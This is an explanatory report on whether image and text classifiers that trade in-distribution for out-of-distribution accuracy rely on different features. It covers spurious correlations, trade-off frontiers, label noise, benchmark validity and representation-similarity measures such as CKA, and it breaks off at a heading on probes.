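# Do models that trade in-distribution accuracy for out-of-distribution accuracy use different features?

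## What is the trade-off frontier, and what is being asked about it?

An image classifier that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds can use either the bird or the background. The bird's bill, feet and plumage show which kind it is. The background is also informative, because ducks and gulls usually appear in front of water and woodpeckers usually do not. Both work on ordinary photographs, but they give different answers for a duck in a bamboo forest.

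Some models are more accurate than others on data like their training data, but less accurate on data that differ from it. When no model is best on both, the best available models form a trade-off frontier. The question is whether models at different points on that frontier use different features.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned the bird problem into a test. Its dataset, Waterbirds, combines photographs of birds with backgrounds from a separate collection of scenes, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. *Just Train Twice* (2021), which uses the same data, reports that 95% of each kind of bird have the matching background in the training images, while the test images divide each kind evenly between land and water. A classifier that used only the background would therefore score 95% on new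 images mixed like the training set, 50% on the evenly divided ones, and 0% on the images where bird and background conflict.

So an accuracy figure means little unless we know which distribution the examples came from. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from a distribution that differs from the training data in a stated way. The difference must be stated because one classifier can have several OOD accuracies, as the imaginary classifier does with 50% on one distribution and zero on another. For Waterbirds, the usual OOD figure is worst-group accuracy. Researchers sort the images into the four combinations of bird and background and report the model's accuracy on the combination where it does worst.

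A feature is a property of the input that a model represents and can use in its prediction. The shape of the bill is a core feature, because its relation to the label holds in both distributions. The background is a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in the training distribution but that relation changes or disappears in the other one. This report uses "spurious" to mean that a correlation fails to generalise. Bell and Wang (2024) surveyed the literature in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* and found that researchers also object to correlations because they are irrelevant to the task, because a person would not use them, or because their use does harm. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one. Bell and Wang give the example of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because the moon drives both. Neither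 causes the other, but the relation is stable enough to predict with, so it would not count as spurious under the definition used here.

Ordinary training has no preference for core features. The standard procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), looks for the model θ with the lowest average loss on the n training examples:

θ(ERM) = argmin over θ of (1/n) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Here the loss ℓ measures how far the model's prediction for input xᵢ is from the correct label yᵢ. Using a background that matches the label 19 times out of 20 lowers the average loss, so ERM favours it. If the background matched every time, "follow the bird" and "follow the background" would fit the training data equally well, and the loss could not separate them. Models trained on that data could still differ in their generalisation strategy, which describes how a model treats inputs where the rules that fit its training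 data disagree.

### Which models are on the frontier

The trade-off frontier comes from economics, where it is called the Pareto frontier. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) applies the idea to fairness and accuracy, and defines the frontier as the set of models that cannot gain on one measure without losing on the other. Finding that set exactly requires full knowledge of the data distribution. Experimenters have only the models they have trained, so in practice the frontier consists of the models that no other available model beats on both ID and OOD accuracy. Five invented bird classifiers show how this works.

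| Model | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 62% | on the frontier |
| B | 95% | 78% | on the frontier |
| C | 91% | 86% | on the frontier |
| D | 93% | 74% | B beats it on both |
| E | 96% | 45% | A beats it on both |

Moving from A to B lowers ID accuracy by 2 points and raises OOD accuracy by 16 points. B is at least as good as D on both measures, so D is not a useful compromise between B and C, even though its ID accuracy lies between theirs.

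The Waterbirds results of Sagawa and colleagues contain a small, real frontier. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM, which minimises the average loss, and with group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst-off group. They used each method under three settings of regularisation, which can stop a network from fitting its training data perfectly. Of the six resulting models, the three group DRO models form the frontier, with average and worst-group accuracies of 97.4% and 76.9%, 96.6% and 84.6%, and 93.2% and 86.0%. The ordinary ERM model, at 97.3% and 60.0%, is lower than the first of these on both measures, though the 0.1-point difference in average accuracy is too small to be meaningful. Along the frontier, each point gained in worst-group accuracy requires a much larger drop in average accuracy. Moving from the first model to the second lowers average accuracy by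 0.8 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 7.7, while moving from the second to the third lowers average accuracy by 3.4 points and raises worst-group accuracy by only 1.4.

A frontier is a property of a set of models, not of the task. A sixth bird classifier with 98% ID and 90% OOD accuracy would beat all five in the table and remove the trade-off. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) reports that methods that add knowledge about the task exceed both the highest ID and the highest OOD accuracy obtained in its own experiments on tissue images.

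### The question and its possible answers

The question comes from the same paper, in which Teney and colleagues mostly argue that the trade-off occurs in real data. Near the end, under the heading "Qualitative differences along the Pareto frontier", they suggest in a single sentence that interpretability methods, which are used to study how a model reaches its outputs, could show whether models with different trade-offs "rely on different features and generalization strategies". They did not test this themselves. As an example to follow, they cite *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022), in which Juneja, Bansal and colleagues found that text classifiers trained on the same data fell into groups with different strategies.

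At least three answers are possible. One is that models A and C from the table contain different features. For instance, C may represent the shape of the bill, while A never learned to. In that case, no adjustment to A's final step would make it as robust as C, because A lacks the necessary information.

Or both models may contain the same features and weight them differently. Let b, a number between −1 and 1, be the evidence from the bird, positive for a waterbird, and let g be 1 for a water background and −1 for land. Suppose a model outputs "waterbird" whenever b + wg is above zero, where w is the weight on the background. If w is 0.2, the background decides the output only when the bird is hard to make out. If w is 0.8, the background overrides all but the clearest birds. Some weight on the background improves accuracy on images like the training set, where the background is a good guide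 to what a blurred bird is, but lowers accuracy on images with the backgrounds swapped. A whole frontier could come from models that share every feature and differ only in w.

The third possibility is that the models apply different rules to the same features. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to classify strings of brackets. Each training string satisfied both or neither of two rules. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The other also requires proper nesting, which means the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point in the string. All the models reached at least 99% ID accuracy. On strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested, some models followed the counting rule and others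 the nesting rule. Both rules can use the same running totals of opening and closing brackets. The counting rule compares the totals only at the end, while the nesting rule compares them at every position.

These answers can overlap. If "a closing bracket came too early" counts as a feature, only the nesting models have it, and the bracket case falls under the first answer. A large enough change in w also amounts to a change of rule for any duck in a forest. Still, the answers differ on whether turning A into C would take new features, new weights on the old ones, or a different computation.

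### Presence and reliance

Telling the answers apart requires distinguishing the features present in a model from those it relies on. A feature is present if an observer can read it from the model's internals, and the model relies on it if changing the feature changes the prediction.

The features a network has learned can differ greatly from the ones its predictions rely on. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) showed this on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird had its matching background. A ResNet-50 trained on it by ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 38.4%. On test images with plain grey backgrounds, the same network reached 94%, compared with 95.5% for a network trained only on birds against grey. Evidently the network had the bird features, but the background outweighed them. It had started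 from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, so it may have already had much of what it needed to recognise birds. But Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on simpler composite images, and they could still decode the core feature from the internal activations of some networks that scored 0% on the worst group.

The opposite mistake is to find a feature and assume that the model uses it. Researchers usually test for presence with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe is trained separately from the model, so a successful probe shows that the information is available but not whether the model uses it to make predictions. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested use directly by removing properties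 such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, a language model, and measuring how much its word predictions suffered. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it affected those predictions. Other evidence suggests that models do use some of the information that probes find. Belinkov describes work by Giulianelli and colleagues in which changing activations with the help of a probe for singular and plural improved a language model's performance on examples of verb agreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, repeats the warning about probes and adds that a probe may pick up something correlated with its target, such as word frequency instead of part of speech.

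The first answer is about which features are present, so a probe that fails on A and succeeds on C would support it. For the second to be true, the features must be equally present in both models, but the models must rely on them to different degrees. A probe alone can't establish this. The third is harder to test because two models can contain the same features, respond to a change in each of them, and still combine them differently.

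### Which models to compare

A comparison of A with C runs along the frontier, because one model has better ID accuracy and the other has better OOD accuracy. Comparing A with E involves no trade-off, since their ID accuracies are nearly the same and A has better OOD accuracy. Much of the best evidence on features comes from equal-ID comparisons like this one.

The two correspond to different reasons why models fail on new data, which *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes. The first is a structural conflict, as in a classifier of skin lesions that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case the model with the highest ID accuracy has to use it, and a model that ignores it has lower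 ID accuracy. The second is an underspecified training procedure, which can return many models that have equally good ID accuracy but behave differently elsewhere. Changing the random seed may be enough to get a different model, and a more robust one need not have lower ID accuracy. Teney and colleagues call the structural conflict "misspecification", and only misspecification would leave more than one point on the frontier even with better luck in training.

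Comparing models with equal ID accuracy rules out the explanation that one is just better trained for its original task, but it can't show what a robust model gave up. Teney and colleagues complain that researchers who keep only models with high ID accuracy see a "thin vertical slice" of the plot. Comparing models along the frontier has a different weakness, because ID and OOD accuracy both change. The most robust Waterbirds model also stopped training early, and its features might differ from the others' for that reason alone. An equal-ID comparison helps here, because Sagawa and colleagues stopped an ERM model early too. That model had 93.8% average accuracy, close to the robust model's 93.2%, but its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. A feature that both early-stopped models share is unlikely to explain why one of them is robust.

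Teney and colleagues chose an example that does not quite match their question. It is a study by Juneja and colleagues of classifiers that differed only in random seed and had similar ID accuracy, so it is closer to a comparison at equal ID accuracy than to one along a frontier.

Whether the models use different features matters because two models with the same ID and OOD accuracy can behave differently on a third distribution. Two bird classifiers may both score 95% ID and 78% OOD, one because unusual backgrounds mislead it and the other because it handles small birds badly. The first would do worse on photographs of large birds in car parks. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) tested language models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It measured each model's accuracy on seven unfamiliar datasets throughout training,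 subtracted the accuracy predicted from its ID score, and compared the remainders across datasets. There was no general pattern. For some models and pairs of datasets, a better-than-predicted result on one dataset went with a better-than-predicted result on the other, while for others the relation was negative. One model, OPT 30B, reached 86.0% on one unfamiliar dataset and 49.7% on another, where guessing gives 50%. The study covers a single task and controls for ID accuracy, so it does not follow models along a frontier. Its results still make it unsafe to treat one OOD score as a measure of general robustness. Knowing which features a model relies on would give some basis for predicting its accuracy on a new dataset.

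## When does higher out-of-distribution accuracy cost in-distribution accuracy?

For some years, the evidence suggested that there was usually no trade-off between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. Researchers who plotted one against the other for many models mostly found that the two rose together. If that always held, the model with the best ID accuracy would also have the best OOD accuracy. The trade-off frontier would then be a single point, so models could not differ along it.

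### The evidence that the two accuracies rise together

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case for this view in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, measured each on an ID test set and an OOD test set, and plotted one accuracy against the other. Before plotting, they rescaled both accuracies with the probit transform Φ⁻¹, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The transform stretches the ends of the scale, so the step from 98% to 99% is about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%.

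On this scale the models lay close to a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in accuracy on a later dataset of the same kind. For accuracy on satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing the size of the model, the amount of training data or the length of training moved models along the line but not off it.

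Miller and colleagues also offered a theory. Suppose the label y is +1 or −1 and the inputs are normally distributed around μy in d dimensions, with variance σ² in each. In the OOD data, the mean μ becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Then for a linear classifier, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 log(2/δ) / d)

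The right-hand side shrinks as d grows, which leaves a straight line with slope α/γ. This happens because a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights, so a shift in that direction barely affects the classifier's output. But the proof holds only if Δ is independent of the classifier. A spurious feature violates this condition because training puts weight on it and its relation to the label later changes.

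Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions, including Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from several hospitals. On this dataset, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

In *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared them on 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. They saw the rising line on only some of the pairs. On others, models with nearly equal ID accuracy had very different OOD accuracies, so the points formed a vertical line. On still others, every model did badly on the OOD data, or the points formed a cloud. They never saw a falling line, and concluded that maximising ID accuracy was still a good way to maximise OOD accuracy.

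### Trade-offs in real data

Teney and colleagues found the missing pattern in Camelyon17. The task is to decide whether a patch of tissue contains tumour, and the OOD patches come from a hospital that is not in the training data. They took ten DenseNet-121 image networks that the dataset's creators had trained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction. They did this for each network with ten new seeds and for one to ten epochs, or passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 ERM classifiers.

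These classifiers covered a narrow range of ID accuracy, so Teney and colleagues also trained sets of 24 classifiers with a loss that pushes them apart:

L = L(classification) + λ L(diversity)

L(diversity) = Σ over images x, Σ over pairs i < j of ∇ₕgᵢ(h) · ∇ₕgⱼ(h), with h = f(x)

Here h is the list of features that the frozen network f computes for image x, and gᵢ is the i-th classifier. The gradient ∇ₕgᵢ(h) measures how much the classifier's highest class score changes as each feature changes. If two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way, their gradients have a large dot product, so lowering the sum makes them respond to different features. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the set of weights for the highest-scoring class, so the loss acts directly on those weights. With λ set to 10, this method added 24,000 classifiers.

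In nearly all of the ten networks, OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose over the epochs of ordinary training. The effect was small, and some plots show it only when enlarged to a range of about two percentage points. The diverse classifiers made it much clearer because they reached higher OOD accuracies at lower ID accuracies. In some networks, both accuracies rose at first, then OOD accuracy fell while ID accuracy kept rising, so there may be a point after which further ID gains reduce OOD accuracy.

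This comparison is along the frontier. All the classifiers trained on one network receive the same frozen features and can differ only in how they weight them, so the trade-off within each network cannot come from some classifiers having features that others lack.

The design also explains why earlier studies missed the pattern. The ten networks differ far more than the ERM classifiers trained on any one of them. The plotted OOD accuracies lie between 45% and 70% for one network and between 65% and 90% for another. When Teney and colleagues put all ten networks on one plot and kept only the ERM classifiers trained for ten epochs, they got the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had seen. Pooling the networks hid the small declines behind the large differences between networks, and fixing the number of epochs removed the variation that produced the declines.

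Teney and colleagues then used standard training methods on five more datasets, recorded both accuracies after every epoch, and found inverse patterns between the two on four of the datasets. One was WildTime-arXiv, where a small language model, BERT-tiny, sorts abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories and the OOD abstracts come from a different period. The trade-off appeared across epochs and seeds of a single training method, and also across methods. On Waterbirds, it appeared in fine-tuned ResNet-50s and in linear classifiers on a frozen ResNet-50.

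On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or non-toxic, classifiers trained on frozen features showed almost no trade-off, while fully fine-tuned models showed a clearer one. On Waterbirds, by contrast, reweighting fixed features was enough to produce a trade-off. The trade-off on CivilComments may therefore depend mostly on changes to the features themselves, but this isn't certain, because fine-tuning also gives a model more freedom to fit the training data in other ways.

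On a dataset of yearbook portraits, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rose together over most of the range and stopped doing so only among the best models. The two accuracies can therefore be positively correlated across all models even when the best models form a trade-off frontier. But a frontier of two or three close points is weak evidence of a real trade-off, because different models will often score highest on any two finite test sets by chance.

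Reviewers objected that Miller and colleagues had never claimed the linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy was universal. Teney and colleagues agreed, but replied that later work had assumed it was, and had even used that assumption to justify selecting models by ID accuracy.

### How a spurious feature creates the trade-off

The vertical line is a sign of underspecification, where extra information, such as training data from more hospitals, could single out the robust solution without lowering ID accuracy. The falling line is a sign of misspecification, where ERM leads away from the robust solution. More examples from the same distribution would not help in that case, because they would contain the same misleading correlation.

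A small calculation shows how the conflict arises. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and give every example two features, each with independent normal noise of variance 1. The core feature has mean y in both distributions. The spurious feature has mean 1.5y in the ID data and −1.5y in the OOD data, so it is the better guide in the first and misleading in the second. A classifier multiplies the core feature by cos t and the spurious feature by sin t, adds the results, and predicts the sign of the sum. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so the sum also has variance 1, and therefore

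ID accuracy = Φ(cos t + 1.5 sin t)

OOD accuracy = Φ(cos t − 1.5 sin t)

| Angle t | Weight on core feature | Weight on spurious feature | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.00 | 84% | 84% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 | 95% | 55% |
| 56.3° | 0.55 | 0.83 | 96% | 24% |

ID accuracy peaks at 56.3 degrees, where the weights are in the same ratio as the ID means, and ERM with plenty of data would end up there. Between 0 and 56.3 degrees, every increase in t raises ID accuracy and lowers OOD accuracy, so all these classifiers are on the frontier. Beyond 56.3 degrees both fall. (Negative angles would raise OOD accuracy further by using the spurious feature in reverse, but nothing in the ID data would lead training to them.)

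The amount of ID accuracy lost per point of OOD accuracy gained changes along the curve. Moving from 56.3 to 30 degrees lowers ID accuracy by less than 2 points and raises OOD accuracy by 30. Gaining another 30 points or so of OOD accuracy lowers ID accuracy by more than 10. The first steps away from the ERM solution lower ID accuracy only slightly because it is nearly flat around its peak. The group DRO models on Waterbirds had a similar pattern, with a small loss of ID accuracy in the first step and a large one in the second.

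How much the correlation changes also matters. Suppose the spurious feature only weakens in the OOD data, to a mean of 0.5y. OOD accuracy is then highest at 26.6 degrees, because some weight on the feature still helps. From 0 to 26.6 degrees, both accuracies rise, from 84% to 94% ID and from 84% to 87% OOD. From there to 56.3 degrees, ID accuracy rises to 96% while OOD accuracy falls to 83%. Teney and colleagues saw this rise and fall in some of their networks, and the falling part is short enough that researchers could miss it.

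Teney and colleagues prove a related result for linear regression. Adding a spurious feature to the model lowers ID loss and raises OOD loss if the feature's relation to the target changes enough between the distributions. They also informally order the patterns by the size of the shift. Under a mild shift, such as from ImageNet to a close replica, the accuracies rise together. Larger shifts lead to underspecification, where the accuracies form a vertical line or show no clear trend, and still larger ones lead to misspecification, where the line falls. Under the most severe shifts, no model does well on the OOD data. Size is only a rough guide. In the calculation, the trade-off depends on how the shift affects a feature that helps on ID data, and even a huge change in something the classifier ignores would not affect its accuracy.

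### The part played by label noise

ID and OOD accuracy can rise together even when the training data contain a spurious feature. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks to recognise 30 kinds of object in satellite images, after making the kind of object correlate with the geographic region in the training set. With clean labels, networks with higher ID accuracy also had higher OOD accuracy. The researchers then corrupted each training label with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy label, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. Among networks that did not fit every label, for example because training ended early, the relation was still positive, but weaker than with clean labels.

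An experiment with coloured handwritten digits gave similar results, with a positive correlation at low levels of label noise and a negative one at high levels. The OOD test set had a weaker link between colour and label, but it also had no label noise, so colour was not the only difference.

Their explanation involves nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. A model cannot use the core features to memorise a wrong label, because those features point to the right one. It has to use other details of the example, and the more wrong labels it memorises, the more weight these details get. Sanyal and colleagues prove for linear classifiers that OOD errors follow under three conditions:

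- Every nuisance feature that the classifier uses has a weight of at least τ and at most M in size.
- The average shift in the nuisance features pushes against those weights, with a strength of at least γ per unit of weight.
- Correctly classified examples have small margins, meaning that their scores are not far from the decision boundary.

If the classifier uses k nuisance features, the shift lowers the score of an example classified as positive by at least τγk on average. Let C be the largest such score before the shift, and σ a measure of how much the shift varies. When C is below τγk, the probability that the shift reverses the prediction is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

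Γ = k (τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

The bound grows with k, so memorising more noise makes the classifier more fragile. The second condition is the opposite of the assumption behind Miller and colleagues' straight line, that the shift is independent of the classifier. In simulations with noisy labels, Sanyal and colleagues found a negative correlation between ID and OOD accuracy when the shift was within 45 degrees of the direction that hurts the classifier most. The correlation became more positive as the angle approached 90 degrees. They also found that training on larger noisy datasets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise.

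The worked example suggests one possible reason why the spurious correlation did so little harm with clean labels. There, a model using only the core feature gets 16% of examples wrong, so the spurious feature can improve accuracy. But a network that can already recognise the object in a satellite image may gain little from knowing the region. The noise results also make it harder to find the features responsible. If a model with high ID accuracy is fragile because it relies on many small, irrelevant details, a researcher who looks for a single shortcut, such as a water background, may not find one.

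### Do the benchmarks test for spurious features?

A positive line could mean that models seldom rely on spurious features, or that the OOD data do not disrupt those features. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue for the second explanation. They derive conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on spurious features, and show that a strong positive line should not appear when those conditions hold. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, 2024), says that the spurious correlation must reverse in the OOD data or become much weaker relative to the noise. Most of the leading benchmarks show a positive line, so they are poor tests of methods meant to remove spurious features. Here "misspecified"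 describes a benchmark with the wrong kind of shift, whereas above it described a training objective that conflicts with OOD accuracy.

The argument weakens the case that trade-offs are rare, but it doesn't establish that they are common. If a benchmark counts as a good test only when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy aren't positively correlated, researchers can't use the good tests to estimate how often that correlation is missing in practice.

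In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) judged benchmarks without using the line. They asked whether ERM does much worse on some groups than on others, whether the benchmark separates good methods from bad ones, and whether it agrees with benchmarks of similar difficulty. To measure difficulty, they trained one model with ERM and another that gives small groups more weight, then took the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst group. A high value means relying on the spurious correlation is very harmful. Waterbirds scored 1.32 and passed all three tests, while ImageNetBG, another image-background dataset, scored −0.01 and failed all three. A frontier measured on Waterbirds is therefore better evidence about spurious features than one measured on ImageNetBG.

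ID and OOD accuracy can be positively correlated across a whole OOD dataset but negatively correlated on large groups of its examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the OOD examples for groups with a negative correlation. Their method, OODSelect, fixes the size of the subset and uses gradient descent to choose examples that minimize the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset. The table lists the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

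| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (photographs and drawings) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

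On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all the OOD images and −0.60 over the selected 77%. An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose model A has 80% ID accuracy and model B has 90%. B is slightly worse than A on the selected 77% of OOD images (73% against 75%) but much better on the other 23% (80% against 50%). B's overall OOD accuracy is then 75%, against 69% for A. Whether two models show a trade-off can therefore depend on which OOD examples a researcher counts.

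The method searches for subsets where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy are inversely correlated, so it can be expected to find some. However, Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and measured the correlation on another. The inverse correlation persisted, though it was weaker, even when the two sets contained different families of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the selected examples are not merely hard or mislabelled.

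The evidence about which features are responsible is much weaker. The selected X-rays differed from the full set in several ways, including a higher rate of one category of pleural condition (68% against 61%). When Salaudeen and colleagues used language models to describe what the selected images had in common, the descriptions were inconsistent. Zero-shot vision-language models, which were not trained on the tasks' own examples, showed positive correlations on all the subsets (0.62 or higher). This is consistent with the other models having learned something harmful from the ID data. It does not show that the zero-shot models are robust, because the two test sets may be equally familiar or equally unfamiliar to them.

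*ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current methods for estimating a model's OOD accuracy without labelled OOD examples fail on datasets whose groups come from a strong spurious correlation. But when it divided PACS by category, so that the groups had no such correlation, the estimates ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

Newer multimodal models can show a related trade-off. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, on training sets with increasing shares of examples that involve spurious correlations. Accuracy rose on kinds of spurious correlation that were absent from the training set, but fell on examples without spurious correlations. The fine-tuned models differ in their training data, so this isn't a trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy on one fixed task, but it suggests that training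 against shortcuts can reduce accuracy on ordinary examples.

### Gradual reweighting and sudden switches

In the earlier calculation, the classifier moved gradually along the frontier. A second example gives a frontier with only two points. Suppose each feature takes two values, one for each label. The core feature is right 85% of the time in both distributions, while the spurious feature is right 95% of the time in the ID data and 40% of the time in the OOD data. If the weights are positive and unequal, the classifier always predicts the label given by the feature with the larger weight, so its accuracy equals that feature's accuracy. As the weight on the spurious feature rises from zero, the predictions stay the same until it exceeds the weight on the core feature. Accuracy then jumps from 85% to 95% ID and falls from 85% to 40% OOD.

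Both examples involve the same two features and the same kind of change in their weights, but models along the frontier use the same strategy to different degrees in the first example and different strategies in the second.

The shape of a measured frontier doesn't reliably separate these cases. With only a few trained models, even a smooth frontier will have gaps between the measured points. And a model that followed the core feature on a random half of inputs and the spurious feature on the other half would score 90% ID and 62.5% OOD, filling the gap between the two rules. The curve also doesn't show which features a model contains. In the first example, a classifier scores 84% on both distributions whether it computes the spurious feature but gives it no weight or never learned it.

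## How can two models be compared by the features they use?

The invented bird classifiers compute b + wg, where b is the evidence from the bird and g is the evidence from the background. They have the same two features whether w is 0.2 or 0.8, so a list of features would not distinguish them. A comparison has to measure how much each model relies on the background. Some methods measure this from the models' outputs, and others from their activations or their training data.

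### Changing the input

The most direct method is to test both models on a diagnostic set, which contains only examples where two candidate strategies give different answers. For the bird classifiers, these are images where bird and background conflict. If b is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the model with w = 0.2 follows the background on 20% of these images and the model with w = 0.8 follows it on 80%. This measures how much each model relies on each strategy, but only for strategies the researcher thought of in advance. A model that follows the background on 50% of them may be mixing the two rules, or using a third feature that happens to be split evenly across the set.

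A more specific test changes one feature and leaves the rest of the input alone. Shah, Park and colleagues (2022), in *ModelDiff*, define a distinguishing transformation as a change to the input that affects the models from one training procedure much more than the models from another. The effect on procedure i is the average change in loss,

Eᵢ = E[Lᵢ(F(x), y) − Lᵢ(x, y)]

where F is the change, y is a chosen label, and the average runs over inputs and random seeds. Pasting the same patch of water behind every bird would be one such F. The definition is too generous by itself, because for almost any two models someone could construct an imperceptible or bizarre change that affects only one of them. Shah and colleagues therefore add that the feature must occur naturally in the data and mean something to a person.

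Removing part of the input can also mislead us about which features a model uses. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) recall in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that models could often predict whether one sentence follows from another after seeing only one of the two. This revealed shortcuts in the datasets. But a model that can predict the answer from one sentence may still use both when it has them.

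### Overall similarity of activations

Researchers often summarise the similarity of two networks in one number, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for this purpose. They run both networks on the same n inputs and record the activations of one layer from each. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, they compute

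CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared similarities between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. The same number results from asking whether the two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and it equals 1 when the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. It therefore doesn't matter that the neurons come in a different order in each network.

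A high CKA score does not show that two models rely on the same features. The Camelyon17 classifiers that share one frozen network differ only in their final weights, which CKA does not include. The CKA between any two of them at the frozen network's output is therefore exactly 1, even though their OOD accuracies differ.

CKA can also miss a difference in the features themselves, because it gives most weight to the features that vary most. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a small network trained to output two properties of its input, one easy to compute and one hard. The easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the output layer needed both equally. Suppose two networks share a feature with variance 10, and only one has a second, uncorrelated feature with variance 1. Their CKA is 10/√101, or 0.995. If the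 second feature were the shape of the bill, the score would be this close to 1 even though one model lacks that feature.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this weakness on the language model BERT. They deleted principal components, the directions in which activations vary, from its last layer, starting with the smallest. The change measured by CKA did not exceed the usual difference between two random seeds until 97% of the components were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe for a sentence's sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

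They also tested whether CKA tracks robustness. For 100 BERT models with similar ID accuracy but different fine-tuning seeds, they measured each model's CKA distance from the most robust model and the difference in OOD accuracy between those two models. The rank correlation between distance and accuracy difference, averaged over layers, was 0.462. For 100 image networks tested on corrupted photographs, it was 0.041. The BERT result shows that, among models with similar ID accuracy, activations on ordinary inputs can carry some information about OOD accuracy. An older measure, orthogonal Procrustes distance, did somewhat better on the BERT models (0.551) but no better than chance on the image networks (0.060).

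*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA can greatly overestimate similarity when there are many neurons and few inputs, and that a debiased version corrects this. For two layers of unrelated random numbers, with p neurons each and n inputs, CKA is about p/(n + p), so 1,000 neurons give 0.91 with 100 inputs and 0.09 with 10,000. Irrelevant noise can also lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations, according to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025). A survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), describes work in which researchers altered activations to reach a CKA score chosen in advance while barely changing the models' behaviour.

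### Probes

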